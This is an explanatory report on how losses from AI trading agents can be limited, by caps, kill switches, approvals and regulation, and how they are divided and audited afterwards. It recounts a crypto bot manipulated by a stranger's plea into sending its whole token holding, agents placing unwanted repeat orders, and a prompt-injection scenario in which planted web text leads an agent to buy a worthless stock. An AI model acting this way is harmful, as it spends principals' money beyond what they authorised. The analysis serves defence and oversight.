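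Now suppose the account has a daily cap of $1,000 that counts both purchases and sales. The agent reaches the cap after ten orders, which take 30 seconds, and loses $20. To keep that day's loss below $20 without the cap, the customer would have to notice the problem, decide to act and cut off access in less than 30 seconds.

But the capped agent keeps trading and loses another $20 every day until someone stops it. After 44 days its losses reach $880, the same amount the uncapped agent lost in the 22 minutes before the customer stopped it.

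| Daily cap | Loss if stopped after 22 minutes | Loss if stopped after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $880 | The whole $10,000, in just over four hours |
| $10,000 | $200 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | $20 | $200 |

Without a cap, the customer loses $40 for every minute of delay, at any stage. If the platform checked for revocation before each order, it would eliminate the last five minutes of delay and save the customer $200. Noticing the first bad trade immediately would save $560. Detection is probably the longest delay for most customers because it includes the hours when they are asleep or at work, and a bug that appeared at midnight would empty the account by morning.

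Robinhood warns in its risk disclosures that AI-driven strategies can move fast and be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

The calculation assumes that losses are proportional to the amount traded. That assumption suits an agent that trades back and forth, but not one that buys and holds.

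### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about 10% of trading volume in US-listed shares. It didn't use AI agents, but its failure on August 1, 2012 is a useful test because the SEC, the US securities regulator, reconstructed it in detail. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the limits Knight lacked and how it tried to deal with the fault.

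The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and it never retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled.

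The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it didn't own those shares and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

Knight probably spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do rather than detecting the problem. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, beginning at 8:01 a.m., but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff did see large positions building up in one account at the opening. But the firm had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router continued to trade.

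In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too. The repair lengthened the decision delay and raised the order rate. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders without a diagnosis. It would also have interrupted legitimate business, since the router handled at least 1% of US share trading, which may be one reason nobody did it sooner.

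Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, which could have contained the damage, but it hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. If Knight had lost the same percentage on $2 million as it did on the full amount, it would have lost about $140,000. That estimate is probably too high, because Knight's own huge orders had moved prices against it.

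A person had to enforce the limit. Knight's monitoring screen displayed the positions but not the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The screen sent no alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Another group at the firm had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

A limit on total positions could have prevented most of this loss even if Knight hadn't foreseen the missed server, because it applies whatever the cause. The firm's other precautions were narrower. After it lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could also send erroneous orders.

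Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned (SEC, 2013). Customers can ask the same question about an agent. They can't list every way it might fail, but they can ask how much it could lose if every trade were wrong.

### Lobstar Wilde: nothing left to stop

An earlier stop would have saved most of the money Knight lost, but even an instant kill switch would have been too late for the crypto bot Lobstar Wilde.

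Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched the bot in February 2026. He gave it a wallet containing $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million, according to ForkLog (2026). ChainCatcher reports that the bot had full permission to operate the wallet. The wallet wasn't a brokerage account, and the bot could move the money without going through any platform.

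Strangers created a token named after the bot and gave the bot 5% of the supply. On February 22, a user on X asked the bot for 4 SOL, saying his uncle needed tetanus treatment. The bot sent him all of its tokens.

Reports of the amount range from $40,000 to $440,000, mainly because they value the tokens differently. The tokens were worth about $250,000 at the market price when the bot sent them, according to both ForkLog and Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. Selling so many at once pushed the price down, so the recipient got only about $40,000, and the bot could not have sold them for $250,000 that day either. The price later rose, which explains the $440,000 figure.

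The bot probably got the number of tokens wrong. Another X user suggested that it had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number in the raw data it received. It sent about 52,439,000, a thousand times as many. Nobody seems to have confirmed this explanation, and it doesn't quite fit the bot's claim that it had meant to send "four dollars", because 52,439 tokens were worth about $250 at the market price.

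The whole loss came from one transaction, so the order rate and the length of the delay made no difference. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked the transaction at any of the three valuations and still allowed a gift of $250. According to Boston 25 News, Pash had told the bot to "make no mistakes", but the wallet could not enforce that instruction.

Stopping the bot could still have prevented later transfers. Over the next few hours, it set tasks for people on X, such as throwing a stone into a river, and sent tokens worth $500 to some of those who completed them.

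A brokerage account partly shares this weakness, because a market order for the whole $10,000 balance may execute before the customer has read the notification. But the customer could at least sell the shares, whereas Pash could not reverse the transfer.

A waiting period makes a stop more likely to work. If a wallet held every transfer above $1,000 for an hour, the owner could cancel a mistaken one, and smaller transfers would still go through immediately. Waiting periods suit transfers better than trades, because a share's price can change a lot in an hour.

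### Losses within the limits

Sometimes an agent loses money without placing any order that a limit would reject. Jake Nesler, a software engineer, spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he traded, then let it trade in a simulated account with $100,000. In its first week, the agent sensibly did not chase a sudden rise in Nvidia shares, but it lost money on a series of other speculative trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026).

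Nesler wanted speculative trades, but Claude kept choosing large, stable companies, so he repeatedly pushed it to take more risk. A cap on order size would have reduced the losses, but it couldn't have distinguished a bad speculative trade from a good one. Only someone who judged the results as a whole could decide that the strategy wasn't working.

That judgment is difficult. Once Nesler had adjusted the agent to his liking, it gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500. If he had shut it down after the bad first week, he would have missed that gain. But 30 days is too short to separate skill from luck, especially for an agent that takes more risk than the index. With results this variable, the detection delay could run to months, so it makes little difference whether the kill switch then takes a second or an hour.

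Stopping an agent works better than restricting it in advance when the customer learns something that the account's preset limits don't cover. For example, the customer might read that hackers have broken into the news service the agent relies on. The agent hasn't made a bad trade yet, and every order it places may still be within its limits, but the customer can pause it until the service is safe.

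Limits on individual accounts also don't prevent many agents from doing the same thing at once. Roughly 150,000 Robinhood customers have accounts for their own agents. If each customer had set a daily cap of $1,000, those agents could still sell $150 million of the same stock in one morning. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify market swings. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the bank and its partners are considering whether there is a need for market-wide kill switches, a control that individual customers don't have.

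### What the controls cost when the agent is working properly

Any limit tight enough to contain a faulty agent will sometimes block a good trade. Suppose a customer wants to move $8,000 from shares into bonds, but the account limits the agent to selling $1,000 of shares a day, so the move takes eight days. If shares fall 5% after the third day, the customer loses $250 on the $5,000 still unsold. That is more than the faulty agent in the earlier example would lose in 12 days under its cap. Shares might equally have risen, so the delay doesn't cost $250 on average, but it exposes the customer for longer to a risk they had already decided to reduce.

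Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that confining Claude Code, a coding agent, to a closed environment is safe, but that someone has to configure each new capability. An investor who starts trading a new product or opens an account at a second broker has similar work to do, and may find it easier to remove the limit.

A false alarm has a different cost, because it stops everything the agent is doing. Suppose an automatic trigger takes two minutes to halt any agent that trades unusually fast. In the example without a cap, the trigger would cut the loss from $880 to $80, saving $800 for each real malfunction. If each false alarm cost $25 in missed trades, the trigger would be worth having as long as it caused fewer than 32 false alarms per real malfunction.

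With the $1,000 cap in place, the same trigger would save nothing on the first day, because the agent reaches the cap after 30 seconds. It would only prevent the $20 losses on later days. If the customer would have noticed the problem by the next evening anyway, one false alarm would cost more than the trigger saved. A customer with a tight cap can therefore use a less sensitive trigger, or wait to see whether an odd trade was a mistake.

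A false alarm can cost much more than $25 if the agent was managing a risky position and the stop leaves that position unprotected. In a business, other services may also depend on the agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* also says it may be unclear whether the software vendor or the company's chief information officer has the authority to shut an agent down. It is better to settle this beforehand, because arguing about it during an emergency would add to the decision delay.

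### Approvals that nobody reads

Approving each order by hand seems to avoid these drawbacks, but only if the customer reads the requests. The best data on whether people read such requests comes from programming. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

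Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

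The company tested its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Customers trading with their own savings might read more carefully, at least at first.

Claude Code users look more closely at plans than at single actions. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of single actions. Part of this difference may be because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. But the difference suggests that a trading customer would do better to approve one plan each morning, such as "sell $2,000 of technology shares and buy bonds", than 20 separate orders. The platform would still need a cap in case the agent departed from the plan.

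Professional traders click through warnings too. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field, creating a set of orders worth $444 billion. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, without scrolling down to read the rest. A parallel notice, the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, concluded that traders could easily click through such warnings.

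### Using both

Citigroup kept its loss from this mistake to $48 million because it also had limits the trader couldn't override, and because the trader eventually stopped the sale. Fixed limits on single orders blocked $248 billion, and another $7 billion failed to enter the trading system for other reasons. An algorithm then began selling the remaining $189 billion in small pieces, scheduled to last all day. While it ran, automatic checks suspended orders worth another $163 billion.

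The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, when a risk screen showed a position far from what they expected. They cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, after several attempts. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion. If it had sent everything to the market at once, the trader would have cancelled much too late.

The usual monitoring team was on leave, and its replacement didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second monitoring team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

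Better limits would have made the stop unnecessary. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked sets of orders above a total value since 2013, but the London desk had no such block. The FCA found that a block like New York's would have cancelled the entire sale. Citigroup also suspended orders in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. It had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the accident. A customer who loosens an agent's limits for an unusual week could also leave them loose for too long, so a temporary increase should expire automatically.

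Retail customers can use a limit to slow an agent down in the same way. If the platform let the faulty agent in the first example place only one $100 order a minute, the 22-minute delay would cost $44 instead of $880. The agent could still move a large sum over several hours, which a low daily cap would prevent.

A limit can also help with detection, because repeated refusals are a sign that something is wrong. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. A trading platform could pause an agent after three refused orders in a row. In the example, the agent would hit its $1,000 cap after 30 seconds, and the pause would follow about nine seconds later. The customer would lose $20 once instead of every day. A working agent might occasionally hit its cap on a busy day and trigger the pause, so the customer should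 be able to restart it easily.

The right size for a daily cap depends on how soon the customer would notice a problem. Suppose a customer checks the account once a week and is willing to lose $350 before finding a fault. If the main worry is that the agent will trade back and forth at a cost of 2% per trade, a cap of $2,500 is low enough. If the worry is that the agent will spend everything on a token that becomes worthless, the cap has to be $50, which would block most useful trades. The customer could raise the cap to $350 by checking every day.

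## What do financial regulators require, and who bears the loss?

Platforms chose to offer most of the order caps and kill switches described so far. Regulators also require some controls on automated trading, but most of their rules predate AI agents and apply to brokers, trading firms and exchanges. If a retail customer's own agent trades badly, the customer usually bears the loss.

### United States: limits but no kill switch

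The main US rule is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke in 2012. It applies to brokers with market access, meaning those that can send orders directly to a stock exchange or a similar private venue. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires these brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would take the customer past a preset credit limit, if its price or size is outside appropriate limits, or if it looks like a duplicate.

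The rule is meant to keep bad orders from reaching the market. It doesn't mention or require a kill switch, and it doesn't require the broker to be able to cancel orders that are already there.

The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) say that a broker can't substitute cancellation for a limit by letting an excessive order through and immediately sending a cancellation, because the order might execute first. These are staff answers and don't have the force of a rule.

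The broker must also keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so neither the customer nor the customer's agent can raise them. The broker may raise a limit after an order has hit it, but must document the reasons. The rule covers both program-generated and manually entered orders, so an AI agent's orders go through the same checks as a person's.

These checks mainly protect the broker. If a customer has $10,000 in cash and the agent spends it all on one worthless stock, the broker still gets paid, and the order might not breach any credit limit. The duplicate check is more useful to customers because it might catch an agent that repeats a $4,000 sale after losing its connection, as in the earlier example. But the rule lets each broker decide how similar and how close together two orders must be to count as duplicates.

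Some brokers that offer agent connections may not have to comply. SEC staff say the rule doesn't apply to a brokerage that reaches the market only through another broker. The broker with market access must set a credit limit for that brokerage as a whole, not for each of its customers. If the limit is $20 million, an agent that wastes one customer's $10,000 uses 0.05% of it.

The rule also covers only securities. It excludes futures and crypto assets that aren't legally securities, such as bitcoin, so it didn't require Coinbase to offer spending limits for them.

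In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA listed several risks of AI agents, which Ruppert repeats. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, mishandle sensitive data or lack specialist knowledge, and their reasoning may be hard to trace afterwards. A badly designed reward could also lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors.

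According to Ruppert's article, these warnings create no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. FINRA holds that its rules are technology-neutral and still apply when member firms use generative AI. That covers a broker's own agents, but the article doesn't discuss agents that customers bring.

### European Union: a kill switch for firms

The EU requires a kill switch. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately "any or all" of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues, including orders it handles for clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The UK kept the article in its own law after leaving the EU.

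The words "any or all" in Article 12 let a firm choose which orders to cancel, so it can cancel an agent's buy orders and keep its stop-loss orders. The article doesn't require the firm to close positions or withdraw an agent's credentials.

Trading venues need a kill switch too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires them to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in certain cases, such as when the member has a technical fault and can't cancel them itself, or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. The member is normally the broker, so a retail customer would have to go through the broker to use the kill switch.

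EU firms also need limits that apply before an order goes out. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, lists price collars, maximum order values and volumes, caps on the number of messages, and a throttle on how often a strategy can repeat itself. ESMA wrote this non-binding guidance after reviewing firms' controls in response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which a mistaken sale by Citigroup set off. ESMA now specifies that a "hard block" must be one that traders can't override, so most of the warnings that the Citigroup trader clicked through would not qualify.

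ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading covers any trading in which a program decides whether to place an order, or sets its timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves every order. Using a program only to point out opportunities doesn't count. So a fund couldn't avoid the rules by having an employee approve each order that its AI agent drafts.

A firm that uses another company's AI remains fully responsible for it. The firm must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent or help, so a fund that could stop its agent only by sending it a chat message would probably fail this requirement. ESMA also advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after retraining its machine-learning components or replacing an outside provider. Retesting could be a lot of work for a firm that builds on a commercial language model, because the supplier may change the model every few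 months.

None of this applies directly to people who trade their own savings, because they aren't investment firms. But under the briefing, a broker could still be responsible for a customer's agent in two situations.

The first is direct electronic access, in which a client sends orders to an exchange using the broker's trading code. If the client isn't an investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for making sure the client's trading complies with the rules. It must apply its own limits to the client's orders, whatever controls the client has. An ordinary retail connection probably doesn't count as direct electronic access, because the broker handles each order before it reaches the exchange.

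It is unclear whether brokers need the full set of algorithmic trading controls for orders from retail customers' agents. ESMA says that if one market participant's algorithm starts an order and another participant executes it, the one executing it is engaged in algorithmic trading. This would apply to brokers if a retail customer with an agent counts as a market participant. But ESMA's example involves two firms, so it may not have had retail customers in mind.

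### India: rules for retail customers' own programs

India has gone further than the US or the EU in regulating retail customers who automate their own trading. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, defines algorithmic orders as orders generated by automated execution logic. The definition is wide enough to include AI agents, though the circular doesn't mention them.

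SEBI issued the circular on February 4, 2025, and planned to apply it from August. Brokers and software vendors asked for more time, so SEBI (2025) phased it in. From January 5, 2026, SEBI barred brokers that had missed its interim deadlines from signing up new retail customers for API trading. The framework has applied to all brokers since April 1, 2026.

If a customer in Mumbai runs an agent on a home computer and connects it to a broker's API, the rules affect almost every step.

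**Address.** The broker may accept the agent's orders only with an API key unique to that customer and only from a static (fixed) IP address that the customer has registered. The address restriction is optional at Coinbase and Bitfinex but compulsory under these rules. The customer can change the address at most once a week, according to *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, the law firm Finsec Law's summary of the standards from the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE).

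At the broker Upstox, changing the IP address also cancels the customer's existing access tokens (*Static IP Management APIs*, 2026). That notice is dated April 10, nine days after the framework took full effect, but Upstox still described enforcement of the address rule as upcoming.

**Daily login.** SEBI allows only OAuth connections and requires two-factor authentication. Brokers must also end every API session each day, so the agent needs a new login before it can trade the next day. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen token and stops an agent that its owner has forgotten about. Customers who automate the login lose some of this protection.

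NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* confirm that algorithms can't place market orders. The agent has to set the worst price it will accept, which prevents overruns like the $103 purchase under a $100 cap in the earlier Coinbase example, but it can still set a bad price.

The customer must register the agent with the exchange only if it sends more than 10 orders a second. If an unregistered agent exceeds that rate, the broker must reject the excess orders. A customer may share a registered agent only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

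The threshold is far too high to affect most AI agents. At 10 orders a second, an agent could place 225,000 orders in NSE's trading day of six and a quarter hours. The runaway agent in the previous section placed one order every three seconds, a thirtieth of the permitted rate.

### Who holds India's kill switch?

SEBI requires exchanges to have a kill switch that can stop all orders from a particular algorithm, which they recognise by an identifier attached to each order. SEBI calls the switch the "last level of defence" and expects it to trigger automatically under preset conditions.

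Letting exchanges stop algorithms by identifier should work well for registered algorithms. A company that sells an algorithm to investors has to register it, no matter how slowly it trades, and the algorithm can use the same identifier at several brokers. If it malfunctions, an exchange can stop it for every customer at once, which no individual broker could do.

It works less well for a customer's own small agent, which has no unique identifier. NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025) gives the standard code for orders that customers send through an API. The code is twelve 4s followed by a 0, 2 or 4, depending on how the order reaches the market. Thousands of customers' programs may share the same code, so the exchange would need other order details to single out one agent.

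The broker can identify an agent from its API key and registered address, so it is in the best position to stop most AI agents. SEBI's circular nevertheless gives the kill switch to the exchange. It requires brokers to monitor their APIs for prohibited activity but doesn't require them to give customers a kill switch.

NSE's codes also depend on the route an order takes. Orders that someone types into a broker's website carry a code of twelve 1s and count as non-algorithmic. If an agent logs in with the customer's password and fills in the order form, NSE will receive its orders with the same code as a person's.

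An agent that runs on an AI company's servers doesn't fit the framework easily. The rules for customers' own programs are written for orders sent from the customer's registered address, but orders from a hosted version of ChatGPT or Claude would come from the AI company's computers. The other route is for "algo providers", which need the exchange's approval and must run their algorithms on the broker's servers.

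If an AI company counted as a provider, SEBI would probably treat its agent as a "black box", because the user can't see or reproduce the logic. The company would then have to register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. It would have to re-register the algorithm whenever its logic changed, possibly after every model update.

### What the rules would do about one faulty agent

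| | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Rule 15c3-5 | Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | SEBI's 2025 circular |
| Who has to comply | Brokers with market access | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers and exchanges; customers face some conditions |
| Required kill switch | None | The firm and the trading venue each need one | The exchange needs one for each registered algorithm |
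| A retail customer's own agent | Same checks as the customer | Probably outside the rules, unless the broker is responsible for it | Algorithmic orders, with registration above 10 a second |

None of these rules would reliably have stopped the runaway agent in the previous section, which lost $880 in 22 minutes by repeatedly buying and selling $100 of the same asset. If it had traded a little-known stock in the United States instead of a token, its orders might have passed checks on size and credit, because each was small and fully paid for. A simple duplicate check might also have missed them, because the agent alternated between buying and selling.

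The EU's throttle on repeated strategies fits this fault best, but the customer isn't a firm, so they don't have to use one. In India, the agent would be well below the registration threshold. The daily logout there would eventually stop it, but an agent that started in the morning could lose the whole $10,000 in just over four hours, before the market closed.

The rules are of some use to the customer, because a broker that already has to run automatic checks on every order can add a daily cap for agents fairly cheaply. But regulators let the broker decide whether to offer one.

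### What the customer agrees to

Robinhood makes customers responsible for everything an outside agent does. Under its disclosures, customers "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents" and for any use that AI companies make of their data. They must also monitor their positions and check that the agent is working as intended. The new bank account terms at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo also place the risk on customers who use agents.

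Robinhood's brokerage companies belong to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which restores cash and securities missing from customers' accounts when a member brokerage fails. SIPC doesn't compensate customers for bad trades, whether they or their agents made them.

Some of what an agent buys may not have even that protection. Robinhood discloses that SIPC doesn't protect its futures business or crypto held through its crypto company. If an agent sells $2,000 of shares and buys bitcoin with the money, the customer takes on the risk that bitcoin will fall and loses SIPC protection on the $2,000. The agent might not mention the lost protection unless the customer asks.

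In India, if a customer uses a provider's algorithm, SEBI treats the provider as the broker's legal agent and makes the broker solely responsible for handling complaints. For programs that customers write themselves, NSE assigns the profit or loss to the customer and the risk controls to the broker. NSE gives this as its reason for exempting such customers from its monthly test sessions.

### Should platforms pay for some of the losses?

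The best reason to leave losses with the customer is that the customer also keeps the gains. If a broker had to refund losses that agents caused, customers would have a strong incentive to choose reckless agents. For example, a thousand customers could each have an agent bet $1,000 on something with an even chance of gaining or losing $500. About half would win and keep a total of about $250,000, and the broker would owe the other half about $250,000.

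The broker also can't see what the customer told an outside agent to do, so it may not be able to tell whether a large purchase of a speculative stock is a malfunction or what the customer asked for. A broker that had to pay for malfunctions would need to read customers' instructions or limit customers to agents it controls. It might refuse outside agents, and some customers would then go back to sharing their passwords.

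These arguments are weaker when the platform's own controls fail. In the runaway example, the agent lost $680 before the customer revoked its access and another $200 afterward, while the platform still accepted its credential. The customer chose the agent and was slow to notice the problem, so it seems fair for the customer to bear the $680. But the customer could not prevent the later loss, whereas the platform could have checked for revocation before each order. Making the platform pay the $200 would give it a reason to do so.

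Such a rule would also need to cover gains. Otherwise a customer could revoke an agent's access, wait to see how any trades accepted afterward turned out, and claim only for the losing ones. If the platform had to take over every trade it accepted after the revocation, profitable or not, the customer would gain nothing by waiting.

Existing rules separate responsibility for controls from responsibility for investment decisions. Rule 15c3-5 doesn't let a broker hand control of its financial limits to a customer, and ESMA doesn't let a firm transfer its duties to a software supplier. These rules show that regulators are willing to hold a company responsible for a safeguard even if somebody else wrote the trading program, but they don't make the broker repay a customer's losses.

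The case for platform responsibility is also stronger for agents inside a broker's own app, because the broker supplies the program and decides what information it receives. A customer who picks a model from a menu has much less control than one who builds their own agent. Still, if the customer tells an in-app agent to buy speculative stocks and the stocks fall, the broker hasn't done anything wrong.

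Losses from prompt injection are the hardest to assign. If an attacker plants instructions on a web page that trick an agent into buying a worthless stock, the customer didn't want the trade, the platform received a valid order within the account's limits, and the attacker may be impossible to find. The AI company could perhaps have made the model harder to trick. The platform might have noticed many agents suddenly buying the same obscure stock, which no single customer could see. A reasonable compromise would be for customers to bear the early losses and for the platform to bear those that occur after it has clear signs of an attack and fails to act.

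Dividing losses in any of these ways depends on knowing when the customer revoked access, when each order arrived and whether the agent or the customer sent it.

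## What record does a stop leave for later review?

After a stop, the evidence is spread across the broker's servers, the market that executed the orders, the AI company's chat history and the customer's phone. Anyone deciding how to divide the losses has to combine these into an audit trail, a set of time-stamped records that show who or what took each action and under what authority. Platforms show customers only part of this trail, and the law requires brokers to record orders in far more detail than revocations.

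### What a reviewer has to establish

| Question | Who holds the record |
|---|---|
| Which agent and credential placed each order? | The platform for the credential; the AI provider, the intermediary or the user if several agents share it |
| What scope and limits applied at that moment? | The platform |
| What prompted the stop? | Usually only the user; the platform if an automatic trigger caused it |
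| Who or what ordered it? | The platform; also the AI provider if the user stopped the agent by chat |
| When did each part take effect? | The platform for the credential; the exchange for cancelled orders |
| What executed afterwards? | The platform and the exchange |

When a crypto platform runs its own market, the last two rows may both rely on that company's records, leaving a reviewer nothing to check them against.

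When a Coinbase agent looks up its spend limits, it gets only the current ones. If the customer had a daily limit of $5,000 when the trouble started and set it to 0 in response, the lookup now returns 0. The reviewer needs a history of changes, which Coinbase's documentation doesn't describe. A customer can keep a record of the old limits by taking a screenshot of the settings before changing them.

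The reason for the stop may not be written down anywhere. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reviews guidance that an audit entry should include the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the operation, the result of any policy check and a time stamp. The guidance recommends writing the entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it later. For a retail customer, a one-line note such as "10:06, stopped it, bought Ford twice without asking" would do.

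Entries also need enough detail about the action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires seven fields in each audit record, including the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine the action's effect. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the agent called the order tool, without the stock, quantity or price.

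### A timeline of one stop

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy 100 Ford shares through a US broker. The agent buys them, loses its record of the purchase and starts buying again with the $8,000 left in the account. The broker issued the agent's access token at 10:00, and the token lasts 15 minutes. The broker's gateway checks tokens locally, so it would keep accepting this one until 10:15 even if the broker revoked it.

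| Time | Event | Best record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The agent buys 100 shares at $12.00, the first order the customer didn't want | Order records of the broker and the market |
| 10:03 | It buys another 100 at $12.00 | The same |
| 10:04 | It places an order for 300 at $11.90, which stays open | The same |
| 10:05 | The customer reads two trade notifications | The customer's phone |
| 10:06 | The customer disconnects the agent | The authorization server's log |
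| 10:07 | The price falls and the order for 300 executes | Order records of the broker and the market |
| 10:09 | The agent orders 100 more, the gateway accepts its token, and the order executes at $11.90 | The gateway's log and the order records |
| 10:11 | The agent orders 100 more, and the risk check refuses because only $840 is left | The risk check's log |
| 10:15 | The agent's last access token expires | The authorization server's log |

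At 10:20 the customer sells all 600 unwanted shares at $11.50 and loses $260 in total.

The two purchases at 10:02 and 10:03 happened before the stop and account for $100 of the loss. The customer hadn't yet objected, and the broker had no reason to refuse them.

The broker accepted the order for 300 shares while the agent's credential was valid, and the order executed a minute after the stop, for a loss of $120. Who should bear the loss depends on what the platform promised. Crypto.com's kill switch should remove a pending order but not one already in processing, so a reviewer would have to know the order's exact status at 10:06. If a platform promises only to disconnect the agent, the customer has a weaker claim.

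The broker should have refused the 10:09 purchase, which cost the customer $40. To prove this, the customer needs the broker's records of when it revoked the agent's token and when the order arrived, and evidence that the order came with that token. The market's record shows only that somebody bought 100 Ford shares for this account.

The order at 10:11 was refused because the agent had run out of money, but a reviewer could mistake the refusal for the moment when the revocation took effect. The gateway was still accepting the token, and the order would have gone through if the customer had deposited another $1,000 at 10:10. He and Yu's system for cloud computing produces a signed record of each refusal, naming the check that failed, and keeps these records separate from those of actions it attempted. A broker with such records could immediately show that the agent failed the cash check at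 10:11 and that nothing had yet checked for revocation.

Some orders don't fit any of these groups at first. If the broker's server crashes just as it forwards an order, nobody may know whether the market received it. In that case, He and Yu's system treats the permission as used and blocks a retry until there is evidence that the first attempt had no effect. A reviewer should list the order as unknown until the market's records show whether it arrived.

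A wrong clock can also put an order in the wrong group. If the agent runs on a laptop whose clock is four minutes slow, its log will date the 10:09 order to 10:05, a minute before the stop, and the customer will seem to be responsible for the $40. It is safer to take the times of both the stop and the order from the broker, because two events timed by the same clock will be in the right order even if that clock is wrong. In their revocation experiments, Liu and colleagues required the clocks of all 16 machines to stay within 10 milliseconds, because they had to know which requests came after the revocation.

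The broker might claim that it "refused every order after the stop". Zhao proposes that both sides agree beforehand on what that claim covers, which records count, who writes them and what would refute it. One authenticated order at 10:09 would then contradict the claim, but supporting it would take a complete record of the agent's requests. If the gateway's log for those nine minutes is missing, it may be impossible to decide the claim, and the gap shouldn't count in the broker's favor. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real disputes and illustrates it with an invented case about an agent that sends emails.

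### What platforms let customers see

Robinhood sends a push notification for every trade an agent makes and shows a live activity feed in the app. The agent's orders also appear in the account's ordinary history. Customers can monitor outside agents in the same place, according to Robinhood's page for its in-app agents.

The feed covers most of the timeline, since the customer would see the four orders that executed and their prices. Robinhood doesn't mention whether it also includes refused orders or the time a customer disconnected an agent, so the customer might have to ask support what happened at 10:06 and 10:11.

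Robinhood said in its launch announcement that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can "review exactly what you asked the agent to do" and see what the agent did. Finder's summary, carried by Boston 25 News, also lists this review among the safeguards.

It isn't clear how this works for an outside agent, because Robinhood receives the agent's tool calls but not the customer's chat with ChatGPT or Claude. Robinhood might ask the customer for a copy of the chat, or have agents send the customer's request with the order, but the announcement mentions neither.

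The comparison should be much easier for Robinhood's in-app agents. Under the terms of its employee test, Robinhood logged and kept the tester's prompts and the agent's answers, memory and actions. If the public version does the same, one company holds both the instruction and the order. The terms also warned testers not to complain in the chat, because the agent doesn't record or forward complaints. A customer who types "you bought too much, I want my money back" may think they have complained when nobody has received the complaint.

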